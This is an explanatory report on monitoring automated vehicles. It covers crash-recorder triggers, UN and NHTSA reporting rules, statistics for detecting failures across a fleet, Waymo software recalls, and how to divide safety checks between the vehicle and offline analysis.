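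The window would have been slightly too short for the Cruise crash. The robotaxi made its final stop about 8.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, so the images would have ended while it was still dragging her. If the wheel fault the car detected at 5.8 seconds had also counted as a trigger, the images would have continued until 12.8 seconds and shown the stop.

Regulators must also decide how sharp the recorded images need to be. The international working groups had not resolved the question in June 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the summary of a conference talk. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide standing 50 metres ahead takes up about 17 pixels of an image 1,920 pixels wide, but fewer than 6 of one 640 pixels wide. The smaller image might show that someone was there,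 but probably not which way they were facing.

Choosing triggers is harder for lorries than for cars. If a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 15 metres per second hits an identical stationary car and the two stick together, it loses 7.5 metres per second almost instantly. A 40-tonne lorry hitting the same stationary car at the same speed loses only about 0.5 metres per second, as much as it loses in a tenth of a second of hard braking. A trigger sensitive enough to detect this change in speed would also react to ordinary braking.

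In a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), two industry bodies, CLEPA and the international carmakers' organisation OICA, argue that three of the existing data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. They consider the deceleration trigger too sensitive for a recorder that has to keep its data for several months. They would instead combine a detected collision with a signal from the airbag system or with a new independent trigger.

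Collision triggers also fail to record near misses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. With a threshold of one second, for example, such a trigger could save the images when a car narrowly avoids a cyclist, but it would save nothing if the car never detected the cyclist.

Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators must also be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data is on the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's display must show when the ADS was switched on and off, with limits on who can see the exact times, to protect privacy.

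### Following vehicles in service under the UN rules

In the UN rules, the second and third duties are called in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR). The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after release and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences.

The January draft defined these occurrences partly by their consequences, such as an injury that needs medical attention or damage that requires towing. Another test is whether the crash triggered the vehicle's event data recorder, a device in ordinary cars that saves data from the seconds around a crash. The choice of trigger therefore affects both what the vehicle saves and what the manufacturer has to report.

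Guidance on ISMR distinguishes short-term reports on particular occurrences from periodic reports. It also covers safety performance indicators, which are measurements compared against a threshold to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in April 2026 the working group was still drafting examples of occurrences and ways to measure driving outside the ODD.

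Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that its fleet spends at most one minute outside its ODD per 1,000 hours of driving. It then compares the vehicles' logs with weather records and finds that in 2,000 hours they drove for six minutes in snow, which the ODD excludes. That is three times the limit, so the claim is false, even though nobody crashed and the vehicles may not have detected the snow. This check has to be done offline because it depends on information the vehicles did not have.

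ISMR can in principle detect such problems before anyone is hurt, but only if the manufacturer looks for them. The manufacturer chooses many of the indicators when it writes the safety case, so the authority also has to judge whether they are the right ones.

Regulators are discussing a second phase of the rules. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan might have helped Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

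### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It covers vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) or level 2 driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so handing over control just before impact does not exempt the crash from reporting.

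The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to OMB.report. Under the deadlines in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report a crash involving an ADS within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. The same list applies to driver assistance, except for towing.

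A company must report a less serious ADS crash with property damage by the 15th of the month after it learns of the crash if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or the ADS vehicle struck another vehicle or object. The company has between 15 and 45 days to report, depending on when in the month it learns of the crash.

The table applies these rules to a vehicle that is driving itself on a public road.

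| What happens | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle hits a pedestrian | Within five days |
| It brakes for a shadow, the car behind hits it and an airbag inflates | Within five days |
| The same collision causes $1,500 of damage, with no injury, airbag or towing | By the 15th of the next month |
| The same collision causes only $800 of damage | Never |
| It scrapes a bollard, causing $300 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
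| A child jumps out of its path just in time | Never |
| It stops at a dark traffic light and blocks an ambulance | Never |

The three collisions caused by a shadow all start with the same false alarm. NHTSA learns of such a false alarm only if it leads to a collision with serious enough damage, so crash reports alone cannot show whether a monitor brakes too often without need.

The order covers some crashes in which the ADS vehicle touches nothing. If the ADS vehicle brakes for a shadow and the car behind swerves into a third car, the ADS vehicle counts as involved because its braking contributed to the crash.

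The deadlines start when the company receives notice of a crash. That notice can come from vehicle data, a news report or a lawsuit, and the company has to report even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA rejected suggestions to require independent verification first because it wants the reports while the evidence is fresh, and verification would delay them.

In the 2025 version of the order, NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline and stopped requiring reports for some minor crashes and for months without crashes. In 2026 it kept these rules and asked the White House's budget office to approve the data collection for another three years, since the previous approval dated from March 2023. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

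NHTSA turned down requests to add near misses and total mileage to the reports. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. If one company reports 10 crashes in a million miles and another reports 20 in 10 million, the second has twice as many crashes but a fifth of the rate. NHTSA says that it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage in an investigation.

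The order does not specify what companies' vehicles must record. NHTSA regulates event data recorders separately, but in May 2026 it delayed a requirement that they save more pre-crash data, according to NTEA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026).

### The dispute over how much data to require

CLEPA and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation support the UN rules overall but object to parts of the data requirements. The Alliance urged the US government to vote for the technical regulation.

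CLEPA warns that requiring too much data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and slow down compliance. Storing data only for collisions should cost little, since in the earlier example keeping a year's clips at 20 a day cost about $10 per car each month. The objection is stronger if sensitive triggers save clips of ordinary braking, or if vehicles have to keep continuous video. A supplier also has to connect the cameras to the recorder, protect the data from crashes and tampering, and test the result, which could easily cost more than the storage.

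The Alliance says regulators have underestimated the costs. It gives no figure of its own but notes the lack of cost data acknowledged in the technical regulation's preamble. NHTSA estimates that ADS companies will spend about 11,100 hours a year on crash reports, or two hours per report, which is roughly the work of six full-time employees across the whole industry. Some commenters disputed NHTSA's estimates, and the figure excludes the cost of recorders and fleet analysis, but it suggests that filling in the reports is a small part of the burden.

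The Alliance also considers the UN reporting thresholds too broad. It points out that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy, and that minor sensor damage can leave an automated vehicle needing a tow. It would prefer the thresholds in NHTSA's order. Those would exclude the pharmacy visit because they require a trip to hospital, but they also include towing for ADS vehicles, so they would still cover a tow for minor sensor damage.

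The Alliance is also concerned about privacy and lawsuits. The draft gives "authorized entities" access to the recorder's data without defining who they are. People suing a manufacturer in US courts could also demand its recordings and internal safety analyses. The Alliance wants legal protection for these analyses, because an engineer's frank account of a fault might otherwise be used in court as an admission. This protection might encourage engineers to be more open, but it could also make it harder for injured people to prove what went wrong.

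Authorities that investigate crashes or license vehicles have reasons to want more data. The UK government takes part in the UN work on which data investigators need, and Chen and Hynd (2025) provided technical advice for it in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. AAMVA, which represents the US state and provincial officials who register vehicles and license drivers, calls for a central repository of safety data. If a fault causes one odd crash in each of ten states, someone with all ten reports could see a pattern where each state might see only bad luck. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) argues that mandatory crash reports remain essential for identifying defects.

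The two sides' arguments apply differently to reporting and recording. An investigator can usually ask the company later for mileage missing from a crash report, but nobody can recover images of a crash once the vehicle has overwritten them. Regulators can therefore keep routine reports short, but they have to decide in advance what vehicles must record.

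## What analysis across a fleet finds that one vehicle cannot

The law requires analysis of vehicles in service because one car rarely drives far enough to show how often it fails. Engineers can pool the records of thousands of cars to measure the rates of rare failures and notice when an update makes them more frequent.

### Why one car's record is too short

Suppose a software fault causes an event once per million miles, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. One car has an event about once every 20 years, so the company will probably retire it before it logs one. A fleet of 3,800 cars drives 190 million miles a year and has about 190 events, or one every two days.

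The assumed mileage is realistic. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo had an estimated 2,000 vehicles driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, or about 52,000 miles per car per year. The calculation also assumes that every car has the fault, which is reasonable for shared software but not for a loose cable in one car.

An event that has never happened in a fleet may still have a rate above zero. If events are independent and happen at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). It is 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without an event, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a rate is below once per million miles, engineers need three million miles without an event, which would take one car 60 years to drive and the fleet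 six days.

Fleet mileage is useful only if it is evidence about the software now in use. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives a total of 170 million driverless miles for Waymo. If a certain event had never happened in that distance, the rule of three would put its rate below once per 57 million miles. But a new release may have introduced faults, and after four weeks at two million miles a week, it has driven only eight million miles. If the event had not happened in those miles, the rule could only put its rate below once per 2.7 million miles.

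### How long it takes to notice a change

The fleet in the example has 3.6 events a week on average. If an update doubles the rate, the average rises to 7.3, but a week can also have many events by chance. If engineers investigate every week with nine or more events, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 80 weeks at the old rate. At the doubled rate, only 31% of weeks will have that many events, so the engineers have a 77% chance of noticing the change within four weeks.

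Counting events over four-week periods works better. The average count is then 14.6 at the old rate and 29.1 at the doubled rate. If engineers investigate whenever a period has at least 24 events, they will investigate needlessly about once every five years, and they will have an 86% chance of noticing the doubling in the first full period after the update.

A fleet of 100 cars would need almost three years to drive as far as the large fleet drives in four weeks, and a single car would need 290 years. The rarity of the event matters as much as the size of the fleet. For an event that happens once per 100 million miles, the same test would take the large fleet almost eight years.

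Errors are sometimes better measured per encounter than per mile. Suppose a fleet's cars meet 1,000 stopped school buses in August and wrongly pass 10 of them, then meet 4,000 in September, after schools reopen, and wrongly pass 40. The number of errors has quadrupled, but the cars still wrongly pass 1% of the stopped buses they meet. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

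Pooled data can also reveal changes too gradual to see in one car. Suppose the coating on a camera lens slowly clouds over, and the distance at which the car recognises obstacles falls by 1% a month. This distance also varies by about 20% from trip to trip because of light and traffic. Averaging 100 trips a month from one car leaves an uncertainty of 2%, which hides the 1% change. Averaging 100 trips from each of 3,800 cars reduces the uncertainty to about 0.03%.

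However, the seasons affect all the cars at once, so a decline in autumn might only mean that evenings are getting darker. Engineers can check this by comparing cars with old and new lenses in the same city during the same week.

### How a measurement reopens a safety claim

A safety performance indicator connects a measured rate to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a company claims that its cars are safe around schools, and supports this with a narrower claim that they wrongly pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. The company uses simulations and test drives as evidence for the narrower claim before release. Once the cars are in service, the indicator is the number of stopped school buses they wrongly pass, divided by the number they meet.

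If the cars meet 20,000 stopped buses in a month and wrongly pass seven, the rate is 3.5 in 10,000. At the highest permitted rate, the company would expect two violations, and the chance of seven or more would be about 0.5%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

The narrower claim is now unresolved again, and so is the claim about schools that depends on it. Engineers have to find out why the earlier evidence was misleading. The simulated buses may have differed from real ones, an update may have changed the cars' behaviour, or the indicator may be counting wrongly. Meanwhile, the company needs another reason to believe its cars are safe around schools, which it could get by keeping them off bus routes at the start and end of the school day. It could also raise the threshold, but would then have to show the cars are still safe enough at the higher rate.

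Both counts omit school buses that the cars fail to recognise, just as they omit near misses that no trigger detects. Recordings from outside the fleet can help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus in Austin, Texas, that carried cameras to film vehicles passing its extended stop arms.

### A rising rate in the school-bus recall

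In a US safety recall, a manufacturer reports a defect to NHTSA and describes its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software remotely, so the remedy sometimes comes long before the recall. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), every car had received the corrected software by 26 December 2024.

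The later recall over school buses is the clearest case of Waymo using fleet data to find a cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which the company deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

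The first known event happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses. On 30 October the company decided to update the cars before its next regular release, and it updated all of them between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. None of the events led to a collision.

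Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, issued between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so it received about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a single car driving 50,000 miles a year would receive one about every 24 years. Violations must have been more frequent than citations, because some, including the first known one, did not lead to a citation.

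NHTSA used similar reasoning from outside the company. It opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA had a report of only one incident but concluded from the fleet's mileage that earlier ones were likely.

### Failures that a single event revealed

If an event is serious enough, a company can act on it across the fleet without knowing how often such events happen. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected that the water might be too deep, but it slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the company used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. Four days later,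 Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and on 6 May it was still developing the final remedy.

One event is too few to estimate accurately how often a failure happens. If a fleet has had one event in a certain distance, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 events. Even with that uncertainty, Waymo had good reason to restrict all the recalled cars at once, because they all had the same weakness.

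A collision on 8 May 2026 led to the recall over police signals. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when they signalled. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

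Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times.

After such a crash, engineers can search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes. Suppose they find 500 in which an officer stopped a car and then disappeared from its view, and in 20 of them the car started moving too early. They would then know that the failure happens in about 4% of these scenes, without waiting for more collisions.

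### Freeway failures that came back

Waymo's first response to a failure on freeways did not prevent a related one a month later. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures.

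On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It updated them between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software also slowed a car when it detected a possible construction zone.

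More Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three entries into construction zones in Burlingame and a car that tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic.

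After the ban, Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It filed the closed-lane and police-signal recalls on 19 November, while still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The June update may still have had some effect, because the autumn incidents may have had other causes and Waymo may have been driving more miles on freeways.

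Each of the November recalls almost certainly covered 4,488 vehicles, the number that Rivers and AutoSpies both give, citing the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number from the construction-zone recall in June.

The table shows how long Waymo took to respond, counting from the first known event. The vehicle numbers include every car with the defect, though most of these cars never showed the faulty behavior.

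| Failure | Vehicles | Time to an interim measure | Time to a remedy on every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 1,212 | None listed | 753 days |
| School buses | 3,067 | None listed | 56 days |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Same day | Unfinished after 16 days |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 9 days | 79 days |
| Police signals | 4,488 | None reported | 182 days |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Up to 7 weeks | Unfinished after up to 7 weeks |

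### Checking whether the remedy worked

After a company installs a fix, it has to keep measuring the same failure. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which is an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing its fix.

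This could be true even if the fix helped a lot. The first known event came only eight weeks before Waymo completed the update, while the query came almost a year after it. If there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 30 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by 76%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA marked the total count as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The query is also not a finding that the fix failed.

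But the fix did not stop every violation. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The latest, on 12 January, had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

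Waymo would have missed this incident if it had counted only cars that drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus. To test the remedy, engineers have to count every time a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus, whatever the cause. They can then sort the incidents by cause to see whether the original fault is gone and whether another has become more common.

The 12 citations before the fix came at about 1.65 a week. By the rule of three, such a test would need about 18 weeks without a citation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, assuming that the cars kept meeting as many buses. Waymo decided on the recall 15 days after completing the update. Even with no citations in that time, the company could have been 95% confident only that the rate had fallen by at least about 15%.

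Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and acts on it. The share of school bus encounters in which a vehicle wrongly passed the bus, before and after the fix, would be much better evidence.

### The people affected before anyone notices

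Fleet analysis can find failures only after they happen. In the earlier example, the fleet averages 29 events during the four weeks in which engineers are likely to notice that the rate has doubled. That is about 15 more than without the update, and any of them could hurt someone.

Trying the update on 380 cars first would not reduce this number much, because the engineers would still need to see about as many events and would have to wait ten times as long for them. The trial would help more if the update made events a hundred times as frequent, because the 380 cars would then have about five a day, and engineers could stop the release before the other cars received it.

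Some of the Waymo cars that failed were carrying passengers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding to San Francisco in May when their car sped through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade thought they were going to die. The June update may have protected later passengers, but it came after Slade's ride.

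### Who noticed first

Public filings often do not show whether a company's own monitoring found a failure or someone outside reported it. In a letter on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each school-bus incident, including which internal process had found those that nobody had reported. In its recall report a week later, Waymo explained this only for the first known event, which it said it had identified through "field monitoring".

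That event is dated 22 September, the same date as the Atlanta incident in the media report that prompted NHTSA's investigation. Neither document makes clear whether they were the same event. If they were, Waymo may have found it before the media did, or may have searched its logs for it after seeing the report.

Waymo also faced outside pressure before it filed the recall. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it planned to file one. She cited a letter that documented 19 violations in Austin and contained a request that Waymo stop driving when students were being picked up and dropped off.

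The same uncertainty applies to the chains and gates recall, because Waymo does not say when it discovered the problem. Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem through its internal processes and was working on updates when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. The earliest collision NHTSA cited had happened 17 months before the investigation began.

Outsiders notice only some failures. School buses carry cameras, and freeway construction sites have workers and police nearby, but a car that drives into floodwater on an empty road may have no witnesses. A company that waits for complaints will miss such failures and may have fewer recalls than a company that searches its own data.

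## Which functions to monitor on the vehicle and which afterwards

Fleet analysis can show that cars keep passing stopped school buses, but only the car itself can stop for the next bus. Most functions therefore need monitoring both on the vehicle and afterwards, and the company has to decide which checks to run at each stage.

### Six questions to ask in order

1. Can harm follow before an off-board answer could arrive? An answer from a remote person takes seconds, and any connection can drop. If harm can come sooner, the vehicle has to run the check itself.
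2. Is there a safe action to take? An alarm helps during the drive only if the vehicle can then lower the risk. A car that discovers in the middle of an intersection that it has misread the light may be safer driving on than stopping.
3. Can the property be judged from one vehicle's data? A car can measure the gap to the car ahead. It cannot tell whether the latest software passes school buses more often than the previous version did.
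4. Does the check fit the on-board computer? It has to finish in time without slowing the driving software. If it doesn't fit, engineers may find a simpler check for the same hazard, such as looking for laser points where the object list is empty.
5. Are false alarms rare enough? The answer depends on the response. Under the break-even condition, a monitor that only slows the car a little may raise far more false alarms than one that brakes hard.
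6. Can the vehicle keep and send the data that later analysis needs? If not, engineers have to decide which summary, clip or random sample would still answer their question.

A check that fails one of the later questions can usually move off the vehicle, unless the harm is urgent, in which case an offline check would come too late to prevent it. Suppose the best available obstacle check takes one second, but the monitor in the pallet example has only 0.4 seconds. The company could lower the car's speed from 15 to 10 metres per second, which would give the monitor about 1.8 seconds, or keep the car off roads where it has to drive faster.

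### Ten functions of a city robotaxi

The table answers the questions for a driverless robotaxi in a city. The answers are judgements, and they could differ for another vehicle or ODD.

| Function | Harm within seconds? | Safe action | One car's data enough? | Fits on board? | False alarms | Data to keep | Where to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | Yes | Brake | Yes, if another sensor detects the obstacle | Yes, as a simple laser check | Hard to keep rare | Sensor clip | On the car; missed obstacles afterwards |
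| Braking plausibility | Yes | Slow down, then stop | Yes | Yes | Rare | A few numbers per stop | On the car; gradual wear afterwards |
| Localisation | Yes | Slow down, then stop | Yes, with two independent estimates | Yes | Rare | Both estimates | On the car |
| ODD exit | Sometimes | Slow down or pull over | Partly | Yes | Depends on the condition | Conditions and times | Both |
| Sensor soiling | Sometimes | Clean the lens, slow down | Yes | Yes | Cheap if the car only cleans | Sample images | On the car |
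| Traffic-light recognition | Yes | Stop before the line | Partly | Yes | Hard to keep rare | Clip and position | Both |
| Map errors | Sometimes | Slow down | Partly | Yes | Tolerable if the car only slows | Place and mismatch | Both |
| Ride comfort | Rarely | Drive more gently | Yes | Yes | Mostly harmless | Acceleration summary | Afterwards |
| Slow loss of perception quality | No | Service the car | Rarely | Only partly | Cost an engineer's time | Detection distances | Afterwards |
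| Rare rule violations | Sometimes | Depends on the rule | Not for measuring a rate | Simple rules do | Hard to keep rare | Clips and encounter counts | Afterwards; a few strict rules on the car |

Braking plausibility is the easiest function to monitor on the vehicle. If the controller commands a deceleration of 4 m/s² and the car slows at only 2 m/s², the road may be icy or the brakes may be failing. The car should slow down in either case, so the monitor doesn't need to identify the cause.

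Localisation is similar. If one method places the car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and another places it 2 metres to the left, the car can detect that its position estimate is unreliable, even though it cannot determine which method is right.

### The contested rows

When a monitor detects a possible error in reading a traffic light, the safe action depends on the car's distance from the stop line. Suppose a car is approaching a light at 15 metres per second when its monitor finds that two cameras disagree about the colour. At 45 metres from the line, the car can stop by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, which rarely endangers anyone. At 25 metres, it must brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, which may surprise the driver behind. At 10 metres, it can no longer stop before the line. A traffic light monitor is therefore most useful early in the approach, when the light is small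 in the image and mistakes are most likely.

Off-board analysis can compare data from two cars to find errors that neither car's camera data would reveal alone. If one car recorded a green light for northbound traffic and another recorded a green light for eastbound traffic at the same intersection in the same second, at least one of them was probably wrong. This comparison requires accurate clocks but very little storage.

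Map errors are also easier to identify by comparing data from many cars. When a lane edge is not where the map shows it, it is hard to determine from one car's data whether the map or the car's sensors are wrong. If 30 cars report the same mismatch at one corner, the map is probably out of date, but if only one car reports mismatches all over the city, that car probably needs repair. The first car to reach new roadworks has no other reports to rely on, so it still needs to check for mismatches on board and respond cautiously.

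How well a car can detect that it is leaving its ODD depends largely on whether it can measure the relevant condition. It can measure its detection range, for example. If it needs 0.75 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a range of 46 metres lets it stop in time from 16.4 metres per second. If fog halves the range, the car has to slow to 10.9 metres per second. It may be much worse at recognising that the road ahead is about to flood, so a company would have to get that information from weather services.

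Ride comfort can usually be analysed offline, since a jerky ride rarely hurts a seated passenger. In a shuttle with standing passengers, comfort is part of the safety case because harsh braking can cause a fall. The shuttle therefore needs an on-board limit on how sharply it brakes in ordinary traffic.

Slow loss of perception quality can be monitored by comparing cars at the depot, provided that a separate on-board check can catch sudden failures. A car could in principle monitor the loss itself by logging how far away it first detects each object, but a loss of 1% a month is too small to distinguish from the variation between trips. Waiting until cars return to the depot is acceptable because, at that rate, the distance at which a camera recognises obstacles would take more than five years to fall from 90 metres to 46 metres.

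Rule violations are the hardest to assign to either onboard or later monitoring, because breaking a rule is sometimes right. If a lorry has broken down and the only way past is across a solid line, a monitor that blocks the manoeuvre leaves the car stuck, while one that only records the violation lets engineers judge it later. The company could have the car enforce a few rules that have hardly any exceptions, such as not entering an intersection on a red light, and measure afterwards how often its cars break the rest. Both approaches miss violations that the car does not recognise, such as passing a school bus it mistook for a lorry.

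Obstacle detection has the same weakness. A black tyre on the road reflects little laser light, so the camera network and the laser check could both miss it. On-board computing can't help if no sensor has a usable signal, so engineers would have to rely on random samples and outside reports to find such misses.

### Deriving monitors from the safety case

These ten functions are a starting point, and a company also has to show that it has not left out anything important. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) works backwards from the safety case to identify what to monitor. It argues that engineers otherwise tend to monitor whatever data are available or rely only on their own judgement.

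In one method, engineers take each claim in the safety case and identify what could make it false in service. They then decide what evidence would reveal this, what to observe, and which value should trigger a response. For example, one claim is that the test platform represents the real vehicle. This stops being true if someone fits a different camera, so the company has to track hardware changes.

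Hawkins and Ryan Conmy apply the method to a car's object detection and obtain nine monitors. The last column of the table below groups them by the six questions.

| What to monitor | Trigger | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Rate per 1,000 miles is 10% above the test result | Off-board |
| Camera images | Images differ from those the tests covered | On the car, with later review |
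| Vehicle hardware | Notice of a change | Company records |
| Software errors | Someone finds an error in object detection | Company records |
| Operators' incident reports | A possibly hazardous detection incident | Company records |
| Camera calibration | More than six months since the last one | Company records |
| Camera drift | Faster than the design assumed | On the car or at the depot |
| Software version | An unapproved version is running | On the car, before the trip |
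| Lidar output | Object detection receives no lidar data | On the car, immediately |

Only the loss of lidar output clearly needs a response within seconds. Several other monitors are office procedures, which the paper deliberately counts as run-time monitoring.

When a trigger fires, engineers assess which claims it affects. They may find a good reason to keep a claim, such as another sensor making up for the drifting camera. Otherwise they have to act, by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain places or, in extreme cases, taking the fleet off the road. The 10% trigger for missed pedestrians is meant as an early warning. In the example, the test results were comfortably better than the safety requirement, so the cars could exceed the trigger and still meet the requirement.

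That trigger would be difficult to use with little data. Suppose the cars fail to detect one pedestrian per 10,000 miles. Engineers would need about 6.4 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of noticing a 10% increase in that rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The fleet of 3,800 cars in the earlier example drives that far in 12 days, while a single car would need 128 years. The company also has to find the undetected pedestrians, for example in random samples.

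The method makes each monitor easier to justify, because each one protects a particular claim. But it can only find problems that engineers think of when they challenge the safety case, and if the case omits a hazard, the method may produce no monitor for it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left the question of how effective the monitors are in operation to later work.

### Finding signals the vehicle can measure

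A safety case often requires quantities that a vehicle cannot measure. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for finding substitutes. Its performance indicators measure how well a part of the vehicle is working.

The choice of what to monitor starts from both the hazards and what a car can measure. Safety engineers begin with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian on a crossing, and want to know the probability that the car fails to detect the pedestrian. No car can measure this directly while driving, so the specialists who built the perception system may suggest measuring how much several networks disagree. They may also suggest measuring the weather, the time of day and the car's speed, because these affect detection.

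The specialists also begin with known faults, such as direct sunlight, a plastic bag over the lens or an overheating processor. For the processor, they might propose monitoring its temperature or having separate hardware check for a regular signal that it is still running. A coordinator merges duplicate proposals and lists each indicator with its unit, possible values and uncertainty. System engineers then check whether the vehicle can supply them. If one isn't available, the group has to find another indicator or the monitor has to do without that information.

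Schubert and colleagues applied the process in autotech.agil, a German project with about 40 partners and four prototype vehicles. They found that it clarified who had to provide which information, though their software could not formally trace each interface back to the requirement behind it. They were reporting their own experience as developers and had no comparison group. The process does not cover alarm thresholds or, so far, monitoring across a fleet, which they plan to add later. The York method covers both, so the two fit together well.

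### What the French PRISSMA project assigns

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, developed requirements for approving automated vehicles that use AI. These requirements imply a rough division between on-board and later monitoring, although Gava's *Final Report on the Impact of AI in System Engineering Choices* does not sort functions this way.

The vehicle itself has to ensure its immediate safety. Gava assumes that the vehicle must operate safely even if remote supervision or connected infrastructure fails. Hussain and colleagues recommend that the ADS check itself continuously. After starting, for example, it should confirm that it has detected at least one object at its declared detection range, which must be at least 46 metres ahead. It should also slow down when visibility is too low. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, it may resume its trip only when a self-check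 or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause is gone.

Hussain and colleagues rule out real-time learning for urban shuttles. They expect learning to happen afterwards, through regular analysis of recordings to identify situations that call for a correction. This way, the vehicle runs the same software that engineers tested. Manufacturers must also show that wear and ageing will not reduce sensor performance below the required minimum, which addresses part of the gradual loss of perception quality.

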